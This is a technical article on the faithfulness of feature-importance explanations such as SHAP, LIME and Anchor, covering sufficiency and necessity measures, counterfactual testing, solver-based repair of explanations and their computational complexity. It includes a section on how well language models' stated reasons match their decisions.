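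An importance score can also miss the deciding feature when the model's output has no jumps. Létoffé and colleagues show this with a model of two features that can each take any value from 0 to 2. The model is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output can change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. At the instance (1,1) the output is 1, and it stays at exactly 1 for every value of feature 2 as long as feature 1 is 1. Fixing only feature 2 allows outputs from 0 to 3. Feature 1 therefore decides the output, but it again scores zero. The paper reports a score of 1/2 for feature 2, although its formula gives 1/4 for the version of the model it uses. Both values wrongly rank feature 2 above feature 1.

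### Whether SHAP promised anything else

The most basic objection is that these results test SHAP against a claim that Lundberg and Lee never made. They claimed only that the scores measure relative contribution. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that some tools are designed to order features, not to select a sufficient set.

Huang and Marques-Silva reply by quoting Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who proposed Shapley values for explaining predictions in 2010 and wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction receives a contribution of 0. In the four-feature tree, feature 1 is irrelevant but has the largest score, which seems to contradict that claim.

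Whether it is one depends on the meaning of "influence". The Shapley formula guarantees a zero score only for a feature that never changes w(S). Feature 1 of the tree changes it for seven of the eight sets it can join, so SHAP does not break this rule. The rule also works in only one direction, so the defenders are right that a zero score does not imply that a feature has no influence.

Marques-Silva and Huang quote a stronger claim from the same 2010 paper, that the contributions reflect any effect the features might have on the output. This is much harder to defend, because feature 1 decides the output in the two-feature model but has a score of zero. Someone who reads that score as "no contribution" will wrongly conclude that the feature can be ignored.

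A more technical defence relies on the sign of the scores. In the four-feature tree, the output is 0, the irrelevant feature has a positive score, and the relevant features have negative scores. Reading only the negative scores as reasons for a 0 would give features 2, 3 and 4, which is the minimal sufficient set. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this argument because feature 1 is needed neither to keep the output nor to change it. A better answer is their count of all four-feature classifiers. In 11.65% of them, at least one instance has an irrelevant feature that outranks a relevant one with the same sign, so sorting by sign would not separate the two.

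Critics can also question whether logical relevance is a good measure of importance, since a feature is either relevant or not, with no degrees in between. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with high debt except applicants aged exactly 101. For a 40-year-old with high debt, age is logically relevant, because debt alone does not guarantee the refusal. SHAP would give age a score close to zero, which most applicants would find more informative.

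Marques-Silva and Huang defend their standard by arguing that simpler explanations are better and that an irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the output. These arguments justify leaving out irrelevant features, but they don't show that a feature that matters for one input in a million deserves the same standing as one that matters for half of them. The objection therefore succeeds against relevance as a measure of importance. It is weaker against sufficiency as a test of guarantees, because even a rare exception breaks a guarantee.

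He and Shaposhnik (2025), whom Létoffé and colleagues quote, accept that studies have found limitations in SHAP but say that it has proved effective and has contributed to discoveries published in journals such as *Science*. They also note that Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP. They also doubt that expert checks of the scores are enough, because these are error-prone for complex models.

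Neither side's argument settles much. A discovery confirmed by other experiments stands whether or not SHAP ranked the features correctly, and it shows that the scores can suggest useful hypotheses. Telling an applicant why she was refused is a different use, because usually nobody runs a further experiment to check the scores.

The counterexamples are easy to check by hand, but the argument based on them comes largely from one group. Marques-Silva is an author of every paper cited here for them. NeurIPS, the conference that published SHAP, rejected the refutation paper in 2023, and its authors invite readers to read the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM* later accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

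### Scores that start from sufficiency

Létoffé and colleagues propose to keep the Shapley formula and replace the characteristic function:

w(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient set, and 0 otherwise.

The corrected score credits a feature only when adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient. This happens at least once for every relevant feature, when it joins the other members of a minimal sufficient set. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no negative contributions cancel this credit. An irrelevant feature gets no credit, because any sufficient set that contains it would be sufficient without it. The corrected score is therefore positive for all relevant features and zero for irrelevant ones.

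In both the two-feature model and the three-feature tree, feature 1 now scores 1 and every other feature scores 0. For the switch, feature 2 scores 2/3 and the other two score 1/6 each. The new function also works for non-numeric classes such as "reptile", and relabelling the classes leaves the scores unchanged.

The correction also loses information. For the scorecard applicant with high debt, a short history and low savings, any two of these problems are enough for a refusal, so each gets a corrected score of 1/3. SHAP gives the debt a higher score than the others because the lender assigns it an extra point. An applicant might want to know this when deciding which problem to tackle first.

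Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, similarly criticize scores that use only sufficiency. These scores give two insufficient sets the same value, 0, even if one rules out far more counterexamples than the other. Their alternative counts the counterexamples that each minimal change set allows and divides the credit for ruling them out equally among the features in the set.

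One example is a classifier with three features, any two of which are sufficient for the instance. The first correction gives all three features equal scores. The minimal change sets are also the three pairs, but they allow different numbers of counterexamples: one for features 1 and 2, four for features 1 and 3, and two for features 2 and 3. The new scores for features 1, 2 and 3 are 5/6, 1/2 and 1, so feature 3 ranks first and feature 2 last. SHAP gives 0.19, 0.14 and 0.28 when all inputs are equally likely. This is the same order, so in this example the expected output preserves a distinction between the features that the first correction discards.

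The paper also includes a case from a real application. For one former prisoner in a dataset on rearrest, SHAP, the new score and another logic-based score all had the same top four features: age, prison violations, prior convictions and whether the crime was against property. The order and some lower-ranked features differed. One instance is weak evidence, but it shows that the methods do not always conflict.

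Huang and Marques-Silva warned in 2023 that a score that is zero for irrelevant features and no others would be hard to compute. For some classifiers, including certain logical circuits, there are fast methods for computing exact SHAP scores, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. No fast general method is known for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists think none exists. Computing the score exactly would show whether a feature is relevant, so it must be at least as hard.

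The tool that computes corrected scores, nuSHAP, therefore samples orders of the features instead of going through all of them. For complex models, it also tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, and accepts a set if the sample contains no counterexample. An accepted set may still have a counterexample outside the sample, so this second approximation brings back the original problem in a milder form.

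Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings of nuSHAP and SHAP on 50 instances from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images of handwritten digits. Both tools used the same sampled inputs. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares the top five features and gives most weight to the first few. It is 0 when the two lists share no features and, with the settings used here, about 0.97 when they are identical. The ranges below cover the dataset averages for both ways of sorting SHAP's features, by signed score and by absolute score.

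| Model | Datasets | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2 | 0.69–0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 0.31–0.53 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3 | 0.19–0.42 |
| Boosted trees | 3 | 0.05–0.43 |
| Neural network (images) | 1 | 0.00 |

The authors conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools, which is fair for the images but not for the decision trees. On mux6, which has six features, the average agreement is about 0.70, whereas two random orderings of six features would average about 0.30. Agreement is lowest for boosted trees and the neural network, the kinds of model for which people most need explanations. This is partly because two short lists drawn from hundreds of pixels can easily have nothing in common.

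A low overlap shows that the tools measure different things, but not that SHAP is wrong. The comparison uses nuSHAP as the reference and counts a score as misleading when it disagrees with logical relevance. Readers who want to know how much each feature moved the expected output have no reason to accept that definition. It is the better starting point for readers who want a guarantee, though nuSHAP's sampling weakens that guarantee.

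A short list of features can be optimistic even when the corrected scores are exact. The toad's explanation needs all seven features that the Zoo classifier uses, so each has a corrected score of 1/7 and the other nine score 0. Any list of fewer than seven features is therefore insufficient for the classifier's decision, even though the ranking is correct.

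## Top-k lists tested for sufficiency and necessity

A top-k list can be optimistic even when every score behind it is reasonable. Suppose that a lender approves anyone who has a valid passport and at least one proof of income, either a payslip or a bank statement. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is

f = x₁ AND (a OR b),

where x₁ is the passport, a the payslip and b the bank statement. An applicant with all three documents is the instance (1,1,1), and the output is 1, an approval. Suppose also that all eight combinations of documents are equally likely. Both the example and its arithmetic are illustrative and come from no published study.

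| Documents fixed at "yes" | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| Passport only | 3/4 |
| Payslip, bank statement or both, but not the passport | 1/2 |
| Passport and at least one proof of income | 1 |

The Shapley formula turns these values into scores. The passport adds 3/8 when it comes first (weight 1/3) and 1/2 in any other position (weight 2/3), so it scores 11/24. The payslip adds 1/8 when it comes first (weight 1/3), 1/4 when it comes second after the passport (weight 1/6), and nothing once the bank statement is there, so it scores 1/12. The bank statement gets the same score.

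This ranking is reasonable, since nobody gets a loan without a passport. But the top-1 list, "approved because of a valid passport", is optimistic, because the classifier refuses an applicant who has a passport but no proof of income, the input (1,0,0).

The two proofs of income score low because each can replace the other, so they split the credit for a single requirement. If the lender recorded proof of income as one feature, with a "yes" for either document or both, that feature would score 3/16. When the documents are recorded separately, each scores less than half of that. A top-k list can therefore omit evidence that is essential as a group because no single piece of it is essential.

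### Sufficiency and necessity as degrees

Neither the passport nor the payslip is sufficient for approval under the strict definition, although the passport comes closer. Researchers testing explanations on real models usually measure how close a feature or list comes to being sufficient.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, define two such measures for a set of features S. In the notation used here, with v for the instance, they are

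sufficiency β = Pr( f(x) = f(v), after setting the features in S to the instance's values )

necessity α = Pr( f(x) ≠ f(v), after changing only the features in S ).

In the loan example, β is 3/4 for the passport, 1/2 for the payslip and 1 for the two together. A β of 1 is equivalent to strict sufficiency, provided every input in the feature space has some chance of occurring. For this applicant, α is 1 for the passport but 0 for the payslip, since the bank statement would still secure the loan without the payslip.

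Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, use a different measure of necessity. If c is the condition that an input matches the explanation and y is the output, then

PS = P( output is y | c holds )

PN = P( c holds | output is y ).

PS is the precision of the explanation and agrees with β in this example. PN is the fraction of inputs with this output that match the explanation. Three of the eight combinations lead to approval and two of those include the payslip, so the payslip has a necessity of 2/3 by this measure and 0 by the other. Both figures are correct, but the first describes approved applicants in general and the second describes the effect of removing this applicant's payslip.

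Watson and colleagues also show that, for a binary classifier, the expected output in the SHAP formula is a probability of sufficiency. A SHAP score is therefore the average amount a feature adds to the sufficiency of many different sets. Someone who acts on a top-k list relies on one particular set, whose sufficiency may be quite different from what these averages suggest.

Other measures use the classifier's confidence. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a common one, which keeps the top k features, replaces the rest with stand-in values, and measures how much confidence drops. A small drop counts as good. But this compares the instance with only one altered input, so a list can pass even when there are counterexamples among other inputs. If the stand-in value for the payslip happened to be "yes", a list containing only the passport would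 pass.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) counts a set of features as sufficient if the average output with that set fixed is within a tolerance ε of the original output. Under this definition, adding a feature can make a sufficient set insufficient, which cannot happen under the strict definition. For example, the switch classifier from the previous section returns feature 2 when the switch is 1 and feature 3 when it is 0. For the instance (1,1,1), fixing feature 3 alone gives an average output of 3/4. Fixing the switch as well lowers the average to 1/2, because the output then depends only on feature 2. With a tolerance of 1/4, feature 3 alone is sufficient, but feature 3 together with the switch is not. The paper therefore uses a separate term, "super sufficient", for sets that remain sufficient no matter which features are added.

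### Testing the lists from LIME and SHAP

Mothilal and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP with counterfactual generators, programs that search for inputs close to an instance but with a different output. They used DiCE, which looks for a varied set of such inputs, and their own version of an earlier method by Wachter and colleagues. To test whether a feature was necessary, they let the generator change only that feature. To test whether it was sufficient, they kept that feature fixed and let the generator change all the others. Their formulas count how often the search succeeded:

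necessity = share of requested counterfactuals found by changing only the feature

sufficiency = share found when every feature may change − share found when the feature stays fixed.

They ran the tests on 200 random instances from each dataset. For each instance, they tested the features that LIME or SHAP ranked first, second and third, and requested between one and eight counterfactuals. Three of the datasets are standard benchmarks on income and credit. The fourth comes from a hospital, and a neural network uses it to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted.

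| Dataset | Features | Necessity of one top-three feature | Sufficiency of one top-three feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income | 8 | Mostly low | Near 0 |
| German-Credit | 20 | Below 50%, often below 30% | Near 0 |
| LendingClub | 8 | Almost 100% for LIME's first feature when asked for one counterfactual, lower when asked for more | Below 20% with DiCE |
| Hospital | 222 | Highest for LIME's third feature | Near 0 |

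The dominant feature in the LendingClub data is the loan grade, which the company assigns from credit scores and other information. LIME ranked it first for 98% of the instances and SHAP for 73%. Yet even with the top feature fixed, DiCE could usually still change the output by altering other features. In the hospital data, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about 26% of cases, that third feature was the triage nurse's severity rating.

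The low sufficiency of a single feature is not surprising, since one feature rarely settles a classifier's decision. In a more telling test, reported in the paper's supplement, Mothilal and colleagues kept the whole top-two or top-three list fixed, and sufficiency stayed as low as before. If a generator finds an input that changes the decision while the whole list stays fixed, that input is a counterexample in the strict sense, so the great majority of these lists on Adult-Income and German-Credit were optimistic.

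A feature can have a sufficiency score near 0 even if the output usually stays the same when the other features change. In the loan example, three quarters of the applicants with a passport get the loan, but the passport scores 0 if the generator keeps it fixed and finds the one combination of other features for which the loan is refused. The published measure is therefore much closer to the strict definition than to β, which it is meant to estimate.

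The test can also err by overstating sufficiency when a search misses counterexamples. On LendingClub, the Wachter method gave higher sufficiency than DiCE when generating several counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues attribute this to the method's difficulty in finding several different counterfactuals, not to better explanations.

The necessity results are weaker evidence against the rankings. On German-Credit, changing the features outside the top three almost always changed the output, but there are 17 such features, and the comparison is with changing only one. Necessity also mostly fell from the first feature to the third, which is consistent with the rankings. To save time, the researchers ran SHAP with the median of each feature as its only reference point, and they acknowledged that this may have put SHAP at a disadvantage.

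These tests don't show whether another list of three could have done better than SHAP's. Watson and colleagues compared SHAP's top k features with the best set of the same size, for every k from 1 to 9. They found the best sets with their own method, LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency), which tries every combination of features. To score a set, they took other records, replaced their values for the features in the set with those of the instance being explained, and counted how often the classifier then gave the same output as it had for that instance.

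They did this for 50 applicants in a version of the German credit data and for 25 emails from SpamAssassin, a collection used to train spam filters. They divided each email into a few parts, such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence, and treated each part as a feature. They report that the LENS sets had higher sufficiency at every size.

A method that picks the set with the highest sufficiency is almost certain to do well when lists are compared on sufficiency. The gap still shows that SHAP's lists did not have the highest possible sufficiency for their length. On the credit data, the gap must close at k = 9 because this version of the dataset has only nine features, so both lists include all of them.

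Watson and colleagues also gave 100 of the credit applications to Anchor and asked for rules with a precision of at least 90%. Anchor's rules missed this target for 14% of the applications, while the LENS sets met it for all of them. They used Anchor's default setting because they expected most people to do so, but note that a stricter one might have improved its results. Each additional feature roughly doubles the number of combinations that LENS has to try, so they recommend it only for data with a moderate number of features.

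Later work has supported the main finding but criticised the way the 2020 study measured it. In *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) tested LIME and SHAP on records of more than 200 drilled oil and gas prospects, with 35 attributes each. They argue that DiCE becomes slow and unreliable with so many features, because the data are too sparse for it to find meaningful counterfactuals. So they instead altered one feature at a time and counted the changes in output. They expected the most important feature to be the most necessary and the most sufficient, but in some cases it was neither.

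Their sufficiency score starts from prospects with the opposite output and counts how many switch when one feature takes the instance's value. This measures how well a feature can bring about an output, but a reader of a list wants to know whether the listed features preserve it. Like the 2020 study, the score assumes that one feature can change without affecting the others, which is doubtful for measurements of the same rock.

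### Reasons that language models give for their own decisions

A large language model can write the reasons for its decision in the same response, without trying altered inputs as LIME and SHAP do. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested such reasons in September 2026.

The models performed two tasks, each with 100 inputs. In the first, a model read a synthetic client profile with 18 features, such as age, financial goals and investible assets, and chose one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data. With every decision, the model had to select from a fixed list the three features that had most influenced the decision, and rank them.

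The researchers then tested each feature with altered inputs:

PN = share of trials in which the decision changes when only this feature changes

PS = share of trials in which the decision stays the same when only this feature remains.

For PN in the advisor task, they replaced the feature's value with the valid value most different from it. For PS, they kept the feature and marked the other 17 as unknown. In the risk task, they deleted the passage for PN, and for PS they kept it and deleted the other risky passages. They ran each altered input three times. They always kept the list of advisors and the ordinary request, so PS measures a feature's sufficiency within that setting.

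The study reports averages over eight models, but four of these are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Result | Advisor task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| An uncited feature has a higher PN than the weakest cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited feature has a higher PS than the weakest cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |
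| Rank correlation between stated order and PN | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation between stated order and PS | 0.354 | 0.580 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the stated order always matched the measured one, so with these averages the stated order carries some information but not much. Individual correlations also varied widely. In the risk task, the correlation with PN was 0.711 for Gemini but almost zero (0.014) for Haiku. Across models, attempts to bypass safety rules were the most frequently cited risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more.

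The first two rows of the table probably overstate the problem. In the advisor task, they compare the best of 15 uncited features with the worst of three cited ones, and with only three trials per score, one of the 15 can score higher by chance. The risk task has far fewer uncited features, which partly explains its lower rates. Comparing averages is fairer, though it still selects the uncited features by score. In the advisor task, the three cited features averaged a PS of 0.264, and the three strongest uncited ones averaged 0.261. With two features instead of three, the uncited pair averaged slightly higher than the cited pair, at 0.345 to 0.323.

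These figures don't show how many explanations were optimistic, because Pawar and colleagues scored each feature separately and never kept all three cited features together. Features with low individual scores can be sufficient as a group. In the loan example, the payslip alone secures approval only half the time, but the payslip and passport together always do. The results do show that the models' explanations often omitted the strongest features, which is a different fault from citing too few.

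GPT-5.4 chose features better as its reasoning effort rose from none to high. The share of advisor responses that left out a feature with a higher PS fell from 76% to 40%, and in the risk task from 25% to 3%. The order of the cited features did not improve as steadily.

Sufficiency is a fairer test of these explanations than of SHAP, because the models in this study were instructed to consider it: "If only this feature were known, would it alone determine the outcome?"

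Anyone can check a SHAP score against its formula, but an explanation that a model writes itself has no formula, so the only available check is to alter the input and observe the decision. The model's stated reasons can also change when researchers repeat the same question. When the models could describe the features in their own words, about 93% of the positions in the advisor explanations changed on repetition. Much of that was paraphrase, but with fixed feature names the figure was still about 24%. Ordinary text also has no fixed list of features and no finite set of values to search, so a test can find counterexamples but cannot rule them out.

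### How many features to show

The obvious remedy for an optimistic list is to lengthen it, but its length usually depends on the reader rather than the classifier. Watson and colleagues defend short explanations, arguing that people struggle to keep more than seven things in mind. Mothilal and colleagues stopped at three features because most of their datasets had few. No fixed number suits every instance, since in the Zoo classifier one feature is enough to explain the bear, while the toad needs seven.

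Sometimes no value of k works even for a single instance. Suppose that the lender now asks for at least one form of identification (a passport or a driving licence) and at least one proof of income (a payslip, a bank statement or a tax return). An applicant has all five documents, and all 32 combinations of having or lacking each document are equally likely. The Shapley scores are 0.119 for each form of identification and 0.035 for each proof of income. The table breaks ties in the order in which the documents are listed above.

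| k | Feature added to the list | Matching applicants who get the loan | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passport | 87.5% | Optimistic |
| 2 | Driving licence | 87.5% | Optimistic |
| 3 | Payslip | 100% | Pessimistic |
| 4 | Bank statement | 100% | Pessimistic |
| 5 | Tax return | 100% | Pessimistic |

The second feature adds nothing because the passport already meets the same requirement. Two features can be enough, since any form of identification together with any proof of income guarantees the loan. Six of the ten possible pairs are of this kind, so a pair chosen at random would be sufficient 60% of the time, but the two features with the highest scores always form an insufficient pair.

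The cause is again split credit. If the lender recorded the three proofs of income as one feature, that feature would score 0.115, the same as each form of identification. Splitting it into three moves proof of income from a tie for first place to the bottom of the ranking.

Lengthening the list here only replaces optimism with redundancy. This can still be worthwhile, because finding an unnecessary document is usually less trouble than being refused.

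A longer list does not always include the right features either. Pawar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, to rank all the features for 40 inputs in each task. In 55% of the responses in the advisor task, some feature below rank 3 was more necessary than the weakest of the top three, even though average necessity fell from 0.359 at rank 3 to 0.208 at rank 4, which seems to support stopping at three. In the risk task, the fourth feature was on average far more necessary than the third (0.667 versus 0.202).

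Which features make the list can also depend on chance. LIME uses random samples, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that rerunning it on the same input changed the ranking more than converting a numerical feature into ranges did. The rankings changed little overall, but a small change is enough to swap two features on either side of the cutoff.

A better procedure sets the length of the list by testing the classifier. It adds features in ranked order until they are sufficient, then tries to remove each one. For the applicant with five documents, it stops at the payslip, drops the passport, and returns the driving licence and the payslip, a realistic explanation. The ranking only sets the order in which features are tried, and the guarantee comes from the sufficiency tests.

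Even this explanation doesn't tell the applicant that a bank statement would have done just as well as the payslip. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* points out that a small sufficient set can omit important features, and proposes looking for sets that are also necessary. It defines a set as necessary if the average output returns to its starting level when nothing in the set is fixed. In the first loan example, with one passport and two proofs of income, only the complete list is both exactly sufficient and exactly necessary in this sense. That list is also pessimistic, because it would still be sufficient without one of the proofs of income.

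A plain list of features cannot express "or". The phrase "one form of identification and one proof of income" describes all six minimal sufficient sets and is shorter than most of the lists in the table. LENS partly addresses this by reporting several sufficient sets for the same output, along with the share of cases they jointly cover.

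## How a solver finds counterexamples, and how many explanations fail

Adding features to a list until it is sufficient requires a way to check whether the list is sufficient. Trying out inputs can't settle this, but for some classifiers a solver can. A solver is a program that takes a set of logical constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that no such values exist.

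### Turning a classifier into constraints

To test an explanation, researchers give the solver three things. M is the classifier written as constraints, and E is the explanation, meaning the named features fixed at the instance's values. The third is ¬π, the condition that the classifier does not return the original output π. The query is whether all three can be true together:

E ∧ M ∧ ¬π

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If the solver finds values that satisfy the expression, those values describe a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the named features are a sufficient set. A single query therefore covers the entire feature space.

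Ignatiev and colleagues worked out how to write M for boosted trees, the kind of model that XGBoost builds. They use a yes-or-no variable for each feature, a number r for the score from each tree, and a number v for the total score of each class. In the Zoo classifier, the tree that asks about the tail becomes

tail → r₁ = −0.0547

¬tail → r₁ = 0.0079

v₁ = r₁

where v₁ is the amphibian score. The other six trees follow the same pattern, so the whole classifier comes to 14 implications and seven equations. With 50 trees per class, each v would be the sum of 50 numbers. The condition ¬π for the pitviper is that at least one other class scores as high as reptile or higher, so a tie counts against the explanation.

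A tree with several levels needs one implication for each path from its first question to a final score. Izza and colleagues show this with a classifier that assigns iris flowers to one of three species, using two trees per species. One of the trees for the species versicolor becomes

sepal width < 2.95 and petal width < 1.7 → r = 0.36131

sepal width < 2.95 and petal width ≥ 1.7 → r = −0.18947

sepal width ≥ 2.95 and petal length < 3 → r = −0.21356

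sepal width ≥ 2.95 and petal length ≥ 3 → r = −0.03830

Measurements can take infinitely many values, but the classifier only compares them with a few thresholds. The six trees compare petal length with 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85, so any two lengths between neighbouring thresholds give the same results in every comparison. That leaves five ranges for petal length, two for petal width and two for sepal width, or 20 combinations. No tree uses the fourth measurement, sepal length.

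The solver also needs constraints that connect the thresholds, for example that a length below 2.45 is also below 3. Without them, it could return a flower whose petals are shorter than 2.45 but not shorter than 3. Similarly, if the data record a category such as a person's occupation as a series of yes-or-no variables, a constraint has to make exactly one of them "yes". Even with these constraints, the solver can still return inputs that are possible but unlikely.

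Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers handle constraints that mix logic with arithmetic, and Ignatiev and colleagues used one called Z3. To test Anchor's rule about the pitviper, the solver searches for an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins that the classifier does not label a reptile. The toad is one example. The rule leaves five of the classifier's seven questions open, which allows 32 combinations of answers, and only three of these lead to "reptile". Any one of the other 29 is enough to refute the rule. The solver can also list more of them, which helps a developer see when the rule fails.

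Anyone can check a counterexample by running the classifier on it. A claim that no counterexample exists takes more trust, although Ignatiev points out that solvers can record a proof for separate software to verify. Such a proof is about the constraints, so it applies to the classifier only if the constraints describe the classifier correctly.

Izza and colleagues left PyXAI, another toolkit for logic-based explanations, out of their comparison because an audit, *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025), had found that some of its explanations were incorrect or redundant. Four of the five researchers behind the comparison had also carried out the audit, so it is not an independent judgement on a rival tool. It still shows that a tool's explanations can lack the properties the tool is supposed to guarantee.

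The solver also needs every threshold and score inside the model, whereas LIME and Anchor only need to run the classifier. A lender can therefore check its own explanations, as can an auditor who has the model file, but a refused applicant can't.

### Validating, repairing and refining an explanation

Ignatiev and colleagues built the query into a tool called XPlainer, which has three procedures. Validation tests an explanation with one query. If the explanation fails, repair looks for a sufficient set that resembles it. If the explanation passes, refinement removes any unnecessary features.

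Repair and refinement both start from a set of features known to be sufficient and try to delete each feature in turn. The solver checks whether the remaining features are sufficient without it. If they are, the procedure drops the feature, and otherwise it keeps it. One pass is enough to reach a minimal sufficient set. If freeing a feature allows a counterexample, the same counterexample still exists when fewer of the other features are fixed, so kept features don't need to be tested again.

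Refinement starts from the explanation itself and checks whether each feature can be dropped. For the bear, refining "it has hair and gives milk" takes two queries. The first shows that hair can be dropped, because giving milk is enough to guarantee the output. The second shows that milk is needed, because without it the solver can choose an animal with feathers, which the classifier labels a bird.

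Repair starts from the complete instance, because the explanation has just been shown not to suffice. It tests whether each feature can be removed, beginning with those outside the explanation. This order makes repair more likely to keep the explanation's features, because a feature is more likely to be needed when fewer others remain to guarantee the decision.

The table shows the repair of Anchor's rule for the pitviper, with features tested in the order Ignatiev and colleagues list them. It omits the nine features that no tree uses, since dropping them never affects the output. The scores are those that become possible when the feature is freed, given all earlier decisions.

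| Feature freed | Highest score for another class | Lowest score for reptile | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 0.2853 (bird) | 0.0290 | Keep |
| Backbone | 0.1088 (invertebrate) | 0.0290 | Keep |
| Venomous | −0.0537 (mammal) | −0.0445 | Drop |
| Six legs | 0.1842 (bug) | −0.0445 | Keep |
| Tail | 0.0079 (amphibian) | −0.0445 | Keep |
| Milk | 0.3615 (mammal) | −0.0445 | Keep |
| Fins | 0.1946 (fish) | −0.0445 | Keep |

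The result is the set that Ignatiev and colleagues published: no feathers, a backbone, not six-legged, a tail, no milk and no fins. It keeps two of Anchor's four conditions and adds four others.

The explanation includes the tail only because venom comes before it in the list. Reversing their order would produce an explanation with venom instead. Both explanations are correct, so the column order in the data file determines which one the reader sees.

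A complete repair takes one query per feature, or 16 for the Zoo data. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest first discarding the features the model never uses, which leaves seven queries. They warn that the repaired explanation is not always the closest to the original, because guaranteeing that would be much harder. For the pitviper it is the closest possible, because any sufficient set must add feathers, legs, backbone and either tail or venom to Anchor's conditions, and a minimal one must also drop hair and teeth.

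### What every sufficient set has to contain

A counterexample reveals one gap in an explanation, but there may be others. Minimal change sets, the groups of features whose alteration can change the output with none to spare, give the full list. A simple rule connects them to sufficient sets:

A set of features is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one member of every minimal change set.

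To see why, suppose an explanation contains no member of some minimal change set. All the features in that set are then free to vary, and altering them can change the output, so the explanation has a counterexample. Conversely, suppose an explanation has a counterexample. The features on which the counterexample differs from the instance all lie outside the explanation. Changing them is enough to change the output, so they include a minimal change set, and the explanation contains none of that set's members.

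A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and the rule is called hitting-set duality. Ignatiev traces it to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

The pitviper has six minimal change sets. None of the papers prints this list, which comes from working through the published scores.

| Minimal change set | New output | Does Anchor's rule contain a member? |
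|---|---|---|
| Feathers | Bird | No |
| Six legs | Bug | No |
| Fins | Fish | Yes |
| Backbone | Invertebrate | No |
| Milk | Mammal | Yes |
| Tail and venomous | Amphibian | No |

The tail and venom form a pair because the classifier still returns "reptile" when only one of them changes. Anchor's rule misses four of the six sets, and each missed set gives a separate counterexample. Adding "no feathers" to the rule would exclude the wren but not the worm or the toad. There are exactly two minimal sufficient sets because each must contain the five single features and either the tail or venom.

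Duality works in both directions, since every minimal change set also contains a member of every minimal sufficient set. This helps people who want to know what to change. The scorecard applicant has high debt, a short history and low savings, and any two of these problems are sufficient for refusal. A change set must include a member of each of these three pairs, and the smallest sets that do so are again the three pairs. To get the loan, she has to solve any two of her three problems.

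The same rule leads to a method for finding the smallest sufficient set, which deletion may miss. Izza and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. Keep a list of the minimal change sets found so far, which is empty at the start.
2. Choose as few features as possible that include a member of every set on the list.
3. Ask the solver whether the chosen features are sufficient. If they are, stop.
4. If they are not, use the failure to find another minimal change set, add it to the list and repeat.

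The first choice that passes is a smallest sufficient set, because any sufficient set must contain a feature from every set on the list, and no smaller choice does. For the pitviper, the loop fails six times, finding one change set each time, and succeeds on the seventh attempt with six features.

### How large a model a solver can handle

Explanations are easy to check for some classifiers. If the classifier is a scorecard that adds up points, you can test an explanation by setting every feature outside it to its least favourable value and calculating the total. Izza and colleagues list linear classifiers like this one, and a simple probabilistic classifier called naive Bayes, among those for which a minimal sufficient set can be found in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate as features are added.

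Checking explanations is much harder for collections of trees. Izza and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of features is minimal and sufficient is DP-complete for both boosted trees and random forests, in which many decision trees vote and the majority wins. Problems in DP combine two questions, whether one thing exists and whether another does not. Here, there must be no counterexample for the full set, but there must be one if any feature is dropped.

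The proof shows that a random forest can imitate any logical formula made of alternatives, such as "(a and b) or (c and d) or e". Each alternative gets one tree, which votes yes only when that alternative is true. For n alternatives, the forest also has n − 1 trees that always vote yes. A majority of the 2n − 1 trees is n votes, so the forest returns yes exactly when at least one alternative is true. In the example, three trees represent the alternatives and two always vote yes, so one true alternative is enough for a majority of three out of five. Finding minimal sufficient sets for such a forest amounts to finding prime implicants of the formula, which researchers already knew to be hard.

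Producing a minimal sufficient set is NP-hard for boosted trees, but deletion needs no more queries than there are features. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, finding a smallest sufficient set is harder by one level in the hierarchy of complexity classes, and the loop that finds it may need an exponential number of rounds. In their experiment with five datasets, repairing an explanation took 8.3 seconds on average on the most difficult dataset, whereas finding a smallest sufficient set took 63 seconds. On the other four, neither took more than 1.6 seconds on average.

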